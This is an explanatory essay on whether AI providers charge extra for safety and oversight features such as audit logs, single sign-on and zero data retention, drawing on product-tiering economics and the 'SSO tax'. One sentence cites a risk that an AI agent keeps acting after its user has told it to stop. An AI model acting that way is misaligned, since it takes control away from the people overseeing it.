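# Will AI providers charge extra for safety and oversight features?

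## What is being sold, and whom it protects

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to the same models under several plans. Individuals can chat with a model for free or for a monthly fee. Businesses can buy seats for their staff, and software developers can pay by volume for an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to a model. The plans differ in how much use they allow, which models they include and which oversight features they offer. Oversight features are tools that let a customer see, record, limit or stop what an AI system and its users do. Some come with every business plan, others come only with more expensive plans, and companies bill for a few by use.

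An accountancy practice with twelve staff might want to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on its clients' books. It could start with the Team plan, which includes central billing, spending caps and a shared company login. Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists the price as $20 per person per month on annual billing, so the practice would pay $2,880 a year. If a client's file then turned up somewhere it should not be, the partners might want to find out who had uploaded it and when. For that they would need an audit log, a record of who did what and when that the customer can check later, which Anthropic offers only to Enterprise organisations.

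Enterprise costs more than Team, though the price per seat may be the same. Tech.co, a business technology site, lists an Enterprise seat at $20 a month, the same as a standard Team seat. But Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* sets a minimum of 20 seats for customers who buy online, and the seat fee covers only access, with all use billed on top. The practice would pay $4,800 a year for 20 seats, eight of them unused, before any usage charges. The minimum would hardly affect a company with 200 staff, which needs ten times that many seats and is already too large for Team, which is capped at 150. The audit log therefore has no separate price, but a small firm still pays extra for it through the seat minimum.

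The partner would be in a similar position with ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's plan for small teams. Workspace owners cannot see members' private chats by default, and the plan has no self-service data export, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*.

### Three things that "safety feature" can mean

The practice's missing log is an oversight feature. People also use "safety feature" to mean how a model behaves or the protections a provider runs on its own service. How freely a seller can charge for each differs considerably.

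A model's trained behaviour is what it has learned to do, and to refuse to do, before anyone buys access to it. Customers benefit from a model that follows instructions and does not make things up, outsiders benefit from one that refuses to help build a weapon, and the provider protects its reputation. Anthropic lists the same Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on its Team and Enterprise plans, so a twelve-person practice using Opus gets the same trained behaviour as a bank. To sell worse behaviour to poorer customers, a provider would have to train and run a second model, and would be blamed for whatever that model did. Price could still affect the behaviour customers get, because Anthropic's free plan includes Sonnet and Haiku but not Opus or Fable. If the larger models also behaved better, people who paid more would get better behaviour even though safety was not sold as a feature.

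A provider safeguard is a protection that the provider runs on its own service whether or not the customer wants it. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google runs protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, on every prompt and response, and no customer can disable them.

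Most of the benefit of monitoring goes to people outside the sale. When OpenAI catches a stranger preparing a cyberattack, customers such as accountants gain almost nothing, while the intended victim gains a great deal. Economists call such an effect on outsiders, good or bad, an externality. The provider also gains, because it can enforce its rules. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, may be increasing the customer's own stake. One risk listed in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) is an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. OpenAI also argues for monitoring that can connect separate interactions, because some misuse becomes visible only across several that each look harmless alone.

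A provider could technically drop such safeguards from its cheaper plans, but a fraudster looking for help will open the cheapest account available, so the provider would stop monitoring the accounts fraudsters are likely to use. Exemptions go instead to selected customers. OpenAI approves some API customers for arrangements that keep their content out of the abuse logs, and those customers become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Customers might therefore pay to have fewer provider safeguards.

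Oversight features are for the customer, and a provider can choose which plans include them. The model answers just as well without a log, so a provider can leave logging out of one plan and include it in another by changing an account setting. The accountancy practice benefits most from having a log. Its clients also benefit, since the uploaded files contain their books, but they had no say in which plan the practice bought. The benefit to staff is less clear, because some of the tools that trace a leak also let an employer read what they typed. Oversight features therefore have an externality, though a smaller one than misuse monitoring has, and a firm that weighs only its own risk will tend to buy too few of them.

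### The features themselves

Single sign-on (SSO) lets staff log in to many services through one account that the employer controls. Without it, each person has a separate password for the AI service, and the employer cannot impose its own login rules or shut off access from one place.

SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, for automatically creating and removing employees' accounts on cloud services. When a firm removes a departing employee from its staff directory, the AI service closes that person's account too. Without SCIM, somebody has to remember to close it by hand.

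Forgotten accounts can let intruders in. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, and a partner organisation investigated an incident in which an intruder entered a state government's private network with the credentials of a former employee, a network administrator. The first recommendation in CISA's *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee* is to remove and disable unneeded accounts continuously. A chatbot account gives less access than a network account, although it may hold months of client documents. SSO also provides some protection, because a leaver can no longer sign in through the central login once the employer has closed it. It leaves the largest gap where staff can also sign in with ordinary passwords, as they can on ChatGPT Business, which has SSO but lacks SCIM, according to OpenAI's *SSO for ChatGPT Business*.

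An audit log records who did what and when. A firm without one may suspect a break-in or a leak but can't reliably retrace it. Each line of Anthropic's log gives the time, the event and, where available, the user, the internet address and the device. The events include sign-ins, file uploads, deleted conversations and changes to who can see a project. An owner can export the last 180 days. The export identifies chats only by code, leaving out their text and titles, so the accounting firm's partner could see that a bookkeeper had uploaded a file on a certain afternoon, but not what the bookkeeper then asked Claude to do with it. Mistral AI's *Audit logs* lists the usual purposes of such a record: spotting unauthorised access, tracing the steps that led to an incident and satisfying regulators. Mistral, a French provider, also offers the logs only on its Enterprise plans.

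A Compliance API is an interface that lets a customer export its organisation's AI activity records to its own monitoring tools. Without one, people have to collect the records by hand, usually after something has gone wrong, so a medical practice would get no alert on the day a nurse pasted a patient's notes into a chat. These interfaces provide more than an audit log. Anthropic's covers chat histories and file contents, so the practice could recover the document as well as the name of the person who uploaded it. OpenAI launched its version for customers in finance, healthcare, law and government, and its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes outside software that uses the interface to find and delete personal or financial data.

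A content filter is a separate program that checks prompts and responses for harmful material and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. A customer that runs no filter depends on the model's training and the provider's built-in protections, which may be too loose for, say, a homework helper for ten-year-olds. In Google's *Safety settings*, the customer can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get round the filters. Each has four positions, from off to "block most". The filters score how likely a text is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a sentence saying a robot punched someone might score higher than one saying it "slashed me up", though most readers would think the slashing worse. A customer who sets a high threshold can therefore let through severely harmful text that received a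 low score.

A filter the customer adjusts is an oversight feature, while the protections Google locks in place are a provider safeguard. Both can block the same prompt, and "content filtering" on a feature list could refer to either.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Without it, copies of confidential material may sit on the provider's computers for weeks, where they could be stolen or obtained by court order. Unlike everything else on the list, ZDR limits what the provider can see and doesn't show the customer anything new. It can also reduce what the customer sees. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the Compliance API does not capture sessions run on users' own machines under ZDR. A law firm that wanted both secrecy from its supplier and a full record of its staff's work would have to keep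 part of that record itself. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep material for up to two years if its automated systems have flagged it, and OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law.

### Four ways to supply a feature

Some features, such as OpenAI's abuse monitoring and Google's fixed protections, are on by default.

A provider can offer a safety feature free but leave it switched off. Google's adjustable filters have been off by default since the Gemini 2.5 models. Google cites "the model's inherent safety", by which it means that the model's trained behaviour is good enough to make the extra filters unnecessary for most uses. SSO on ChatGPT Business also comes at no extra charge, but it doesn't work until an administrator has proved that the firm owns its email domain and connected the firm's login system. Setting up either feature takes attention,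 which small firms are short of.

A provider can offer a safety or oversight feature only in a more expensive tier, as Anthropic does with audit logs and SCIM. This choice often depends less on what the feature costs to run than on which customers will pay for it.

A provider can also meter the feature or sell it as an add-on. Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests on to other companies' models, offers zero data retention (ZDR) free when developers request it for individual requests, but charges $0.10 per 1,000 requests to apply it across a whole team. A team that sends a million requests a month would pay $100. Since the same protection is free one request at a time, the team is paying to have it applied automatically, so that programmers can't forget to turn it on.

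Some products do not fit into just one of these categories. Anthropic's Compliance API is part of the Enterprise plan, but Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* says that the organisation's Primary Owner, the person with the highest rights on the account, must first turn it on. A customer can therefore pay for the plan and still export nothing. ZDR from the model makers is harder to classify, because a customer has to qualify for it as well as pay. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it on application, and neither includes it in its small business plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* directs anyone who wants ZDR to its sales staff for a contract, while Anthropic excludes the Team chat product.

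Whether AI providers will charge extra for safety therefore depends on the kind of feature. For each kind, the question is which of the four ways of supplying it providers choose and what might change that choice, such as a rival's better offer, a demand from large buyers, a new law, or a fall in the cost of running the feature. "Extra" here means above the price of the base product, which is the cheapest plan on which a given kind of customer can use the service. The base product is Team for the accountants, the ordinary pay-as-you-go API for a developer, and the free chatbot for a private person. By this definition, a 20-seat minimum is an extra charge even if the price per seat stays the same. A free feature that is off by default is not an extra charge, but it protects the accountants' clients only if somebody at the practice turns it on.

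## 1970 to 2019: the economics of withheld features and weak security

An audit log costs little to keep, and a twelve-person accountancy practice might gladly pay a few dollars a month for one, but a provider can earn more by leaving the log out of its cheaper plan. Economists explained why in the 1970s, in work on monopolists who sell the same kind of good at several levels of quality. Other writers asked why products are so often insecure even when sellers aren't withholding features. They argued that buyers cannot see how secure a product is, and that the harm from weak security can fall on other people.

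A hypothetical provider can illustrate both lines of argument. It has 100 small customers and 20 large ones. The basic product costs nothing to supply and is worth $20 a month to a small customer and $25 to a large one. An audit log costs the provider $1 per customer. It makes the product worth $4 more to a small customer and $40 more to a large one, which has more staff to keep track of and more to lose. The provider knows how many customers of each kind there are but cannot tell which kind a particular customer is, so anyone can buy any plan.

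| What the provider sells | Small customers pay | Large customers pay | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic product only | $20 | $20 | $2,400 |
| Log included for everyone | $24 | $24 | $2,760 |
| A basic plan, and a dearer plan with the log | $20 | $60 | $3,180 |

The provider can charge a large customer at most $60 for the plan with the log, even though the customer values it at $65. The customer could instead pay $20 for the basic plan, which is worth $25 to it, and come out $5 ahead, so the more expensive plan must leave it at least $5 ahead too. Tiering then brings in $2,000 from the small customers and $1,200 from the large ones, less $20 for running 20 logs.

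No small customer gets the log, although each values it at $4 and it would cost $1 to supply. This wastes $3 of benefit per small customer, or $300 a month in total.

### Holding back quality to protect a price

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, gave the general explanation. Their monopolist knows how tastes vary across the market but cannot identify an individual buyer's taste before the sale, so it posts a list of qualities and prices and lets buyers choose. A buyer whose taste for quality is θ gets a benefit of θq from a product of quality q. Each unit costs the seller C(q), which rises with quality at an increasing rate.

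Take two kinds of buyer, n₁ of them with a low taste θ₁ and n₂ with a high taste θ₂. Suppose the seller starts by offering low-taste buyers the quality at which a little more would be worth exactly what it costs, and charges them its full value. High-taste buyers get more out of that cheap version than its price, so the seller has to hold down the price of the better version to stop them trading down. Now the seller shaves the cheap version's quality by a small amount Δq and cuts its price by θ₁Δq. It loses almost nothing on the low-taste buyers, because the quality it removed was worth only about what it cost. But the cheap version has become less tempting to everyone else, and the seller can raise the price of the better one by (θ₂ − θ₁)Δq. Some shaving therefore always pays. If the seller serves the low-taste buyers at all, it stops at the quality q₁ where

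C′(q₁) = θ₁ − (n₂/n₁)(θ₂ − θ₁).

Here C′ is the cost of a little more quality. Under competition the right-hand side would be θ₁, so the rest of the expression measures how far the seller degrades the cheap version. The degradation grows with the number of high-taste buyers and with the gap in tastes. If there are few enough low-taste buyers, the seller sells them nothing. High-taste buyers get the same quality as they would under competition, at a higher price.

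The log is either included or left out, but the same calculation applies. If the provider gave it to the small customers, it could charge each of them $4 more, bringing in $400. But it would have to cut the large customers' price from $60 to $24, losing $720, and spend $100 running the extra logs. Its profit would fall by $420, from $3,180 to $2,760. The provider therefore withholds the log from small customers so that it can keep charging large customers $60.

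The cost of the feature hardly affects whether a provider tiers it. Even if logs cost nothing to run, tiering them would earn $3,200, compared with $2,880 for including them. A provider that tiers for this reason will not move the log into its cheap plan just because storage has become cheaper.

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, quotes the economist Jules Dupuit on why French railway companies in the 1840s ran third-class carriages without roofs. A roof would have cost a few thousand francs. The companies left it off to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third, and so, in Dupuit's words, "to frighten the rich". Anderson saw the same practice in software, where the cheap and expensive versions are often one program with some features disabled in the cheap one.

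*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) studied manufacturers who deliberately damage part of their output so that they can charge different prices. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of Sharp, which made two DVD players and hid one of the control buttons on the lesser model. Sharp could manufacture both at scale and still sell two quite different sets of features.

Deneckere and McAfee found that damage of this kind can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Suppose the provider has 60 large customers instead of 20. If it could sell only one version, it would now serve only the large customers, because selling them the logged product at $65 earns $3,840, while selling it to everyone at $24 earns $3,680. Tiering earns $5,540. The small customers get a basic product where they would have had none, and the large ones pay $60 instead of $65. With only 20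 large customers, the one-version provider would have sold everyone the logged product at $24, so tiering makes each large customer pay $36 a month more. Whether withholding a feature harms customers therefore depends on what the seller would do if it could not withhold it, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### When tiering stops paying

Tiering gains the provider the difference between what a large customer and a small one will pay for the log, multiplied by the number of large customers, but loses it $3 on each small customer. With 20 large customers and 100 small ones, the gains equal the losses when a large customer values the log at $19. Below that, the provider earns more by including the log for everyone. The mix of customers also matters. If large customers value the log at the original $40, a provider with only eight of them and 100 small customers would gain $288 from tiering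 and lose $300.

So the result depends on large customers wanting the log far more than small ones do. McAfee's *Pricing Damaged Goods* shows that whether selling a damaged version is profitable depends on how much of the full product's value it keeps for different buyers. If it keeps the same proportion for everyone, selling it is unprofitable. In the example, the basic product keeps 83% of the full value for a small customer and only 38% for a large one, so the log separates the two groups well. Suppose instead that the log added a fifth to the product's value for both groups, $4 for a small customer and $5 for a large one. Tiering would earn $2,480, less than the $2,760 from including the log for everyone. Spending caps, which Anthropic includes in its Team plan, may be a feature of this sort, since a small office has as much reason as a bank to worry about an unexpectedly large bill.

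A monopolist that sells a single version, and sets both its price and its quality, can also choose the wrong level of quality. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains that the price reflects only how much quality is worth to marginal buyers, who would leave if the price rose slightly, and not how much it is worth to everyone else.

If the log's cost rises to $6 per account, putting it in every account would create more value than it costs, because the log is worth $10 on average across the 120 customers. But the provider can raise its single price by only $4 before the small customers leave. It would earn $2,160 with the log and $2,400 without it, so it leaves the log out, and the large customers go without something they value at $40. Tiering helps here because it gets the log to at least the large customers. A regulator who wanted to set the right quality instead would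 need to know the average valuation, which Spence points out is hard to obtain.

Competition changes the outcome more than any of these adjustments do. Mussa and Rosen compare their monopolist with a market that new sellers with the same costs can enter freely, where the price of each quality falls to the cost of producing it. The basic product would be free, the log would cost $1, and all 120 customers would buy the log. No seller could keep charging $40 for the log on top of the basic plan, because a rival would supply it for $1.

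The small customers gain $23 each from the change and the large ones $59, although the large ones already had the log. Mussa and Rosen found more generally that monopoly takes the most from the buyers with the strongest taste for quality, even though it doesn't change the quality they get. It can also shut out buyers at the bottom. In one of their cases, where tastes are spread evenly upward from zero, competitive sellers serve everyone and the monopolist serves only half. The effect on quality at the top of the range is less settled, because de Meza (1997), in *Product diversity under monopoly*, slightly relaxed their assumption about preferences and found that a monopolist might offer better top versions than competitors would.

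Competition removes the part of a surcharge that exists to divide customers, but not the part that covers cost. The product with the log still costs $1 more than the base product, whether or not the seller lists that dollar separately. If the log cost $5 to run, only large customers would get it under competition, and small customers would be right, for their own purposes, to decline it.

Competition may not go that far in software, where most of the cost is fixed. Mussa and Rosen leave fixed costs out of their analysis. Anderson notes that the first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies very little, so pure price competition would push revenue towards zero. Sellers therefore need to charge by what a product is worth to the customer, and they commonly do this by selling different versions. He adds that switching costs tie customers to their supplier, so a firm can stay very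 profitable even when competing products are cheap to make. An AI provider has to recover the cost of training its models, and it cannot do that by selling logs at a dollar each.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Tiering works only if customers can see the difference between the plans. The accountants can see from a feature list that the Team plan has no audit log, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the Enterprise plan's log records everything it should.

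*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Its example was used cars, where sellers know a car's quality and buyers do not. In Anderson's version, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who think a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

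Akerlof's own model has an even worse outcome, in which no cars sell at all. The quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars whose quality is below p. These have an average quality of p/2 and are worth three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p, whatever it is. Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, but thought the analogy incomplete because people can presumably tell good money from bad.

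The same thing could happen to the $1 log in a competitive market. Suppose some sellers offer a sham log that costs nothing to run and misses the events that matter, and customers cannot tell it from a sound one. A small customer who thinks half the logs are sound will pay $2. Both kinds of seller make money at that price, but those with sham logs make more, so sellers gradually switch to shams. Once fewer than a quarter of the logs are sound, small customers will pay less than $1 and an honest seller cannot cover its costs. The earlier result, that everyone buys the log for $1, assumed that customers could recognise a sound log.

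Hidden quality and deliberate tiering therefore produce different markets. A seller using tiering advertises the better feature and charges heavily for it. In a market for lemons, nobody sells a good version at a high price, because customers will not pay for a difference they cannot check. Buyers can verify single sign-on by logging in, and software firms' charges for it look much more like tiering. A provider's own misuse detection is harder for buyers to check, which makes it far closer to Akerlof's used cars. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) extended this concern to the safety of AI systems in general.

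A trusted inspector could fix such a market. In Akerlof's account, merchants who can identify good cars and guarantee them can make a profit. Anderson doubted inspection in computer security, mainly because of who paid for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor hires a commercial laboratory, which gives it a motive to look for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Managers add to the problem by choosing products they know are mediocre from big-name suppliers, because they won't be fired for that choice.

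### Harm that falls on someone else

Anderson opened his paper with the example of cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson's rule was to expect problems wherever the party that could protect a system would not suffer if it failed.

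He also borrowed a comparison from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect the machine, but hardly $1 to stop strangers using it to attack Amazon. Varian proposed making network operators pay for attacks that start on their networks. The operators could then press their users to install protection, or supply it themselves as part of the subscription. Varian thus expected a change in liability to move a security feature into the base product.

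In the example, suppose that each small customer without a log causes its own clients $10 of harm a month, through leaks that a log would have let someone trace in time. If the clients bear the loss, tiering still earns the provider $3,180, compared with $2,760 for including the log, and the clients, who are outside the sale, lose $1,000 a month. If the law makes the provider pay for the same harm, tiering earns only $2,180, so including the log becomes more profitable. The provider switches once its liability exceeds $4.20 a month per customer without a log.

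Making the small customers liable would also work, as long as they know they are liable and can pay. The basic product's value to them would fall from $20 to $10, because each would expect to pay $10 in damages. To keep both groups, the provider would have to cut the price of the basic plan to $10 and the more expensive plan to $50. Tiering would then earn $1,980, and either way the provider would include the log in every account.

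Liability can also leave some customers without the product. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* finds that a vendor liable for its customers' losses tends to limit its exposure by using pricing to restrict use of the product, even where it also invests more in security. The provider with the log has no reason to do this as long as the log prevents all of the harm. But if each small customer still cost the provider more than $14.80 in damages even with logs, it would earn more by dropping all 100 of them and selling only to the large customers at $65. The small firms, which previously had the product without a log, would then not have it at all.

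Competition also does not correct externalities. If a log costs $5 to run and sells for $5, a small customer who values it at $4 will not buy it, even though it would also prevent $10 of harm to outsiders. The market therefore supplies too few logs, even when every buyer chooses sensibly and every price equals cost.

Security can also depend on the efforts of several people. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares three ways those efforts might combine, using the example of a city's walls. If the defence depends on everyone's total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. That person ignores the wall's value to the neighbours, so the wall is too weak. If everyone is identical, the wall gets no stronger as more people shelter behind it, although the ideal strength rises. The outcome is similar if there are several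 walls and only the highest matters. If the wall is only as good as its lowest section, everybody's safety depends on the person with the least to gain relative to cost, because nobody else has reason to build higher than that person does.

Tracing a leak is often a weakest-link problem. A large company may log everything its own staff do, but if it sends documents to an accountant on a plan without logs, it can trace them only as far as the accountant. To add this to the example, assume that one customer's log can make another's more valuable. Each large customer works with five of the small ones, and its own log is worth $40 if all five keep logs too, and otherwise $10. If the provider withholds logs from the small customers, the large ones will pay only $10 extra for theirs. Tiering then earns $2,580, and the provider earns more by including the log for everyone at $24.

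The best legal remedy also depends on how efforts combine. Where total effort counts, Varian would fine the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, and set the fine equal to everyone else's losses. In the example, that party is the provider, who can add a log for $1. In the weakest-link case, strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm no matter how careful it was, does not in general produce the right effort. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay.

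### What a firm should spend on its own losses

The example simply assumed that a log was worth $4 to a small customer and $40 to a large one. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offer a way to think about where such figures come from. They consider a firm with one set of information to protect. An attack comes with probability t, succeeds with probability v if the firm does nothing more, and then costs it λ. Writing L for tλ, the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z,v). A firm that cares only about averages chooses z to make

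[v − S(z,v)]L − z

as large as possible, which means spending until another dollar saves just a dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S. Information that is already perfectly safe stays safe. With no spending, the risk stays at v. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before, and the risk approaches zero without reaching it. They show that, for two broad classes of function that meet these assumptions, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss and is usually well below that.

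The bound is easy to derive when each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Spending z then reduces the risk from v to v times e^(−kz), where k measures how effective a dollar is. The best amount to spend is ln(kvL)/k if kvL is more than 1, and nothing otherwise. As a fraction of the expected loss, vL, this amount is ln(y)/y, where y is kvL. The fraction reaches its maximum of 1/e when y equals e.

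Suppose k is 0.1, so that the first dollar removes about a tenth of the risk. A large firm with an expected loss of $100 should spend about $23. A small firm with an expected loss of $8 should spend nothing, because even its first dollar would save only about 80 cents. This partly explains why large customers pay so much more for the same tool, because the loss it guards against is larger while a unit of protection costs about the same. But λ includes only the firm's own loss. If the small firm's leaks would also cost its clients an expected $92, the total expected loss would be $100 and $23 of protection would be worth buying, but the firm would still spend nothing if it followed the formula correctly.

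The 37% figure is known well beyond the journal. Gordon told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended the model to small businesses as a guide. Such businesses should be careful with it, because Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat, a single period and a potential loss small enough for the firm to consider only its expected value. They expressly exclude catastrophes. They also assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts, each of which reduces the risk a little.

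When a provider sells a feature only in a more expensive plan, customers must buy all of it or none. For the accountancy practice, moving from Anthropic's Team plan to Enterprise adds at least $1,920 a year before usage charges, and the practice cannot buy part of the log for less. It should upgrade if the Enterprise features would save it more than the added cost, whatever percentage of its expected loss that cost represents. For example, spending $9 to eliminate a $10 expected loss would be worthwhile, even though it is 90% of the loss.

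### Charging people to refuse protection

In the examples so far, charging for security left some customers without it. August, Dao and Kim (2019), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, proposed a charge intended to have the opposite effect. Software makers usually give away patches, the updates that close security holes, but many users never install them. Microsoft released a patch for a critical flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware struck more than 200,000 computers that still lacked it. Attacks like this spread from one unpatched machine to another, so people who do not patch also put others at risk.

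August and colleagues propose that the vendor sell a cheaper version that installs patches automatically and a more expensive one that lets the owner decide whether and when to install them.

In the model by August and colleagues, customers who value the software more also lose more when it fails. A customer who keeps the right to control patching can test and install patches by hand, at a fixed cost, or leave the software unpatched and run a risk that grows with the number of others doing the same. A customer who gives up the right pays less, but an automatic update may occasionally break something. When the right is free, the customers who value the software least tend to leave it unpatched, since they have the least to lose. When the vendor charges for the right, some of them choose the cheaper version with automatic updates. August and colleagues show that charging for the right earns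 the vendor more and leaves fewer machines unpatched, over a range of costs and when the risk of spreading attacks is high. Customers who want control will pay for it, and will pay more when fewer machines are unpatched.

The vendor can earn the extra profit without improving security. August and colleagues also examine a case in which running unpatched is so dangerous that everybody patches. In an illustration using their formulas, the customer who values the software most would pay $1, patching by hand costs 50 cents, setting up automatic updates costs 10 cents, and the expected loss from faulty updates is half the software's value. The vendor raises the price of the version with control over patching from 20 to 25 cents, leaves the automatic version at 20, and earns 6.25% more. Nobody is safer, and some customers who used to test patches carefully now accept automatic ones to save five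 cents.

The effect on society as a whole is mixed for similar reasons. When automatic updating places little burden on customers and the risk of spreading attacks is high, the scheme slightly lowers total welfare, because customers who switch to save money suffer more failed updates and some others stop using the software. When automatic updating is so burdensome that nobody would have chosen it at the ordinary price, the discount attracts customers and welfare rises. Losses from attacks can rise while the number of unpatched machines falls, if the machines still unpatched belong to people with more to lose.

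This differs from the provider's $60 plan in what the vendor sells. The vendor that August and colleagues describe charges a premium for control and includes protection in the cheaper version. They contrast this with selling protection, which leaves customers who decline it unprotected and a danger to others.

The example can be reversed to match. Suppose the large customers keep their own records and would like to switch off the provider's log. The product is worth $65 to them with that right and $29 without it, while the small customers don't value the right and still value the log at $4. The provider can sell the logged product for $24 and charge $60 for a version whose owner may turn the log off. It earns $3,500, more than it made by withholding logs, and all 100 small customers get a log. This works because the large customers want a feature that the small ones do not value. A provider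 that can sell another such feature has less need to use the log to separate large customers from small ones.

August and colleagues say that their scheme does not fit cloud software very well, because the vendor patches its own servers and customers have no updates to refuse. Chat services such as Claude and ChatGPT are cloud software. The closest equivalent for them is probably charging customers to avoid the provider's monitoring for misuse, but a price alone would be a poor way to decide who goes unmonitored. In the patching model, the customers who care least about control accept the protected version rather than pay. A fraudster might care enough about avoiding monitoring to pay the charge.

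## 2018 to 2024: single sign-on and Microsoft's cloud logs

Business software companies were charging extra for security features long before they sold seats for AI chatbots. Two well-documented examples are single sign-on (SSO) and a log showing who had opened which emails. Well over a hundred products offered SSO only in a more expensive plan, and many still do after years of complaints. Microsoft included the email log only in its top plans until the summer of 2023, when spies broke into its customers' mailboxes. Eight days after disclosing the break-in, Microsoft promised the log to customers on its standard plans too.

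### Paying to log in

Under single sign-on (SSO), when a bookkeeper opens an online storage service, the service sends them to their firm's login system instead of asking for a password. The login system checks their identity and issues a ticket, which the service confirms with that system before opening the files. The firm needs both a login system, from a company such as Okta, Microsoft or Google, and a storage service that accepts its tickets. Many software vendors accept these tickets only from customers on an expensive plan, and critics call the price difference the "SSO tax".

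Rob Chahin, a developer who had built SSO himself, publishes a list of these surcharges at sso.tax. Its oldest entries date from October 2018 and its newest from March 2026. A few of them show the range:

| Product | Without SSO | With SSO | Date of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (file storage) | $5 per user a month | $15 per user a month | October 2018 |
| Airtable (databases) | $10 per user a month | $60 per user a month | October 2019 |
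| GitHub (program code) | $4 per user a month | $21 per user a month | April 2020 |
| Overleaf (document editing) | $179 per user a year | $359 per user a year | January 2026 |
| Railway (hosting) | $20 | $2,000 | February 2026 |

At the 2018 prices, the twelve-person accountancy practice would have paid Box $720 a year without SSO and $2,160 with it. Chahin gives percentage increases for 104 products, with a median of a little over 150%, so the plan with SSO typically costs about two and a half times as much as the one without. Another 44 vendors do not publish a price for SSO and tell customers to call.

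These figures exaggerate the general practice somewhat. Chahin leaves out any vendor whose SSO adds only 10% to the price, and he ignores free plans and volume discounts. Many entries are years old, and some are out of date. The 2019 entry for Bitrise, a tool for building mobile apps, shows the price tripling, but Langhammer, in *How small companies get taxed out of security*, found standard SSO in Bitrise's cheaper plans. Each price is also for a whole plan, so a customer pays the full difference for SSO only if it wants none of the plan's other enterprise features.

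### What CISA heard from small businesses

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, agreed with the critics. Through its Secure by Design programme, it asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, partly by including essential protections in the basic product. In *Why SMBs Don’t Deploy Single Sign On (SSO)*, a post on CISA's website, Livingston and Lord applied this principle to SSO and argued that security should be a customer right rather than a luxury good. CISA and the National Security Agency had already written in 2023 that every plan aimed at businesses of any size should include SSO.

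But CISA also wanted to know whether price was what kept small firms from using SSO. For *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024), its staff held focus groups and individual interviews with SSO vendors, network auditors, companies that manage other firms' computers, and small and medium-sized businesses. They picked the first vendors from market research and existing contacts, then asked participants to suggest others. They stopped when they were learning nothing new from the conversations, and let participants comment on a summary of the findings.

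Interviews like these can identify obstacles but can't show how common each one is, and CISA warned that its results do not generalise to all small businesses. It spoke only to businesses that had adopted SSO or were thinking about it. Firms that had never considered SSO might have given quite different reasons for not using it.

Price was an obstacle. Participants objected to the higher charge per user, to minimum seat numbers larger than their staff, and to having to buy bundles of features they did not want. Many small firms kept using passwords, sometimes tracking them in a shared spreadsheet. Passwords look cheaper because no bill shows the hours that staff spend creating accounts, resetting passwords and closing accounts when people leave.

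Several other obstacles would remain even if every vendor dropped its surcharge. Setting up SSO takes technical skill and time. Vendors thought their guides were good enough, but customers described them as incomplete, vague and often wrong. Even experienced users had to file many support tickets. Some firms would first have had to replace old software that could not work with a modern login system. Others had signed long contracts that made it costly to switch suppliers.

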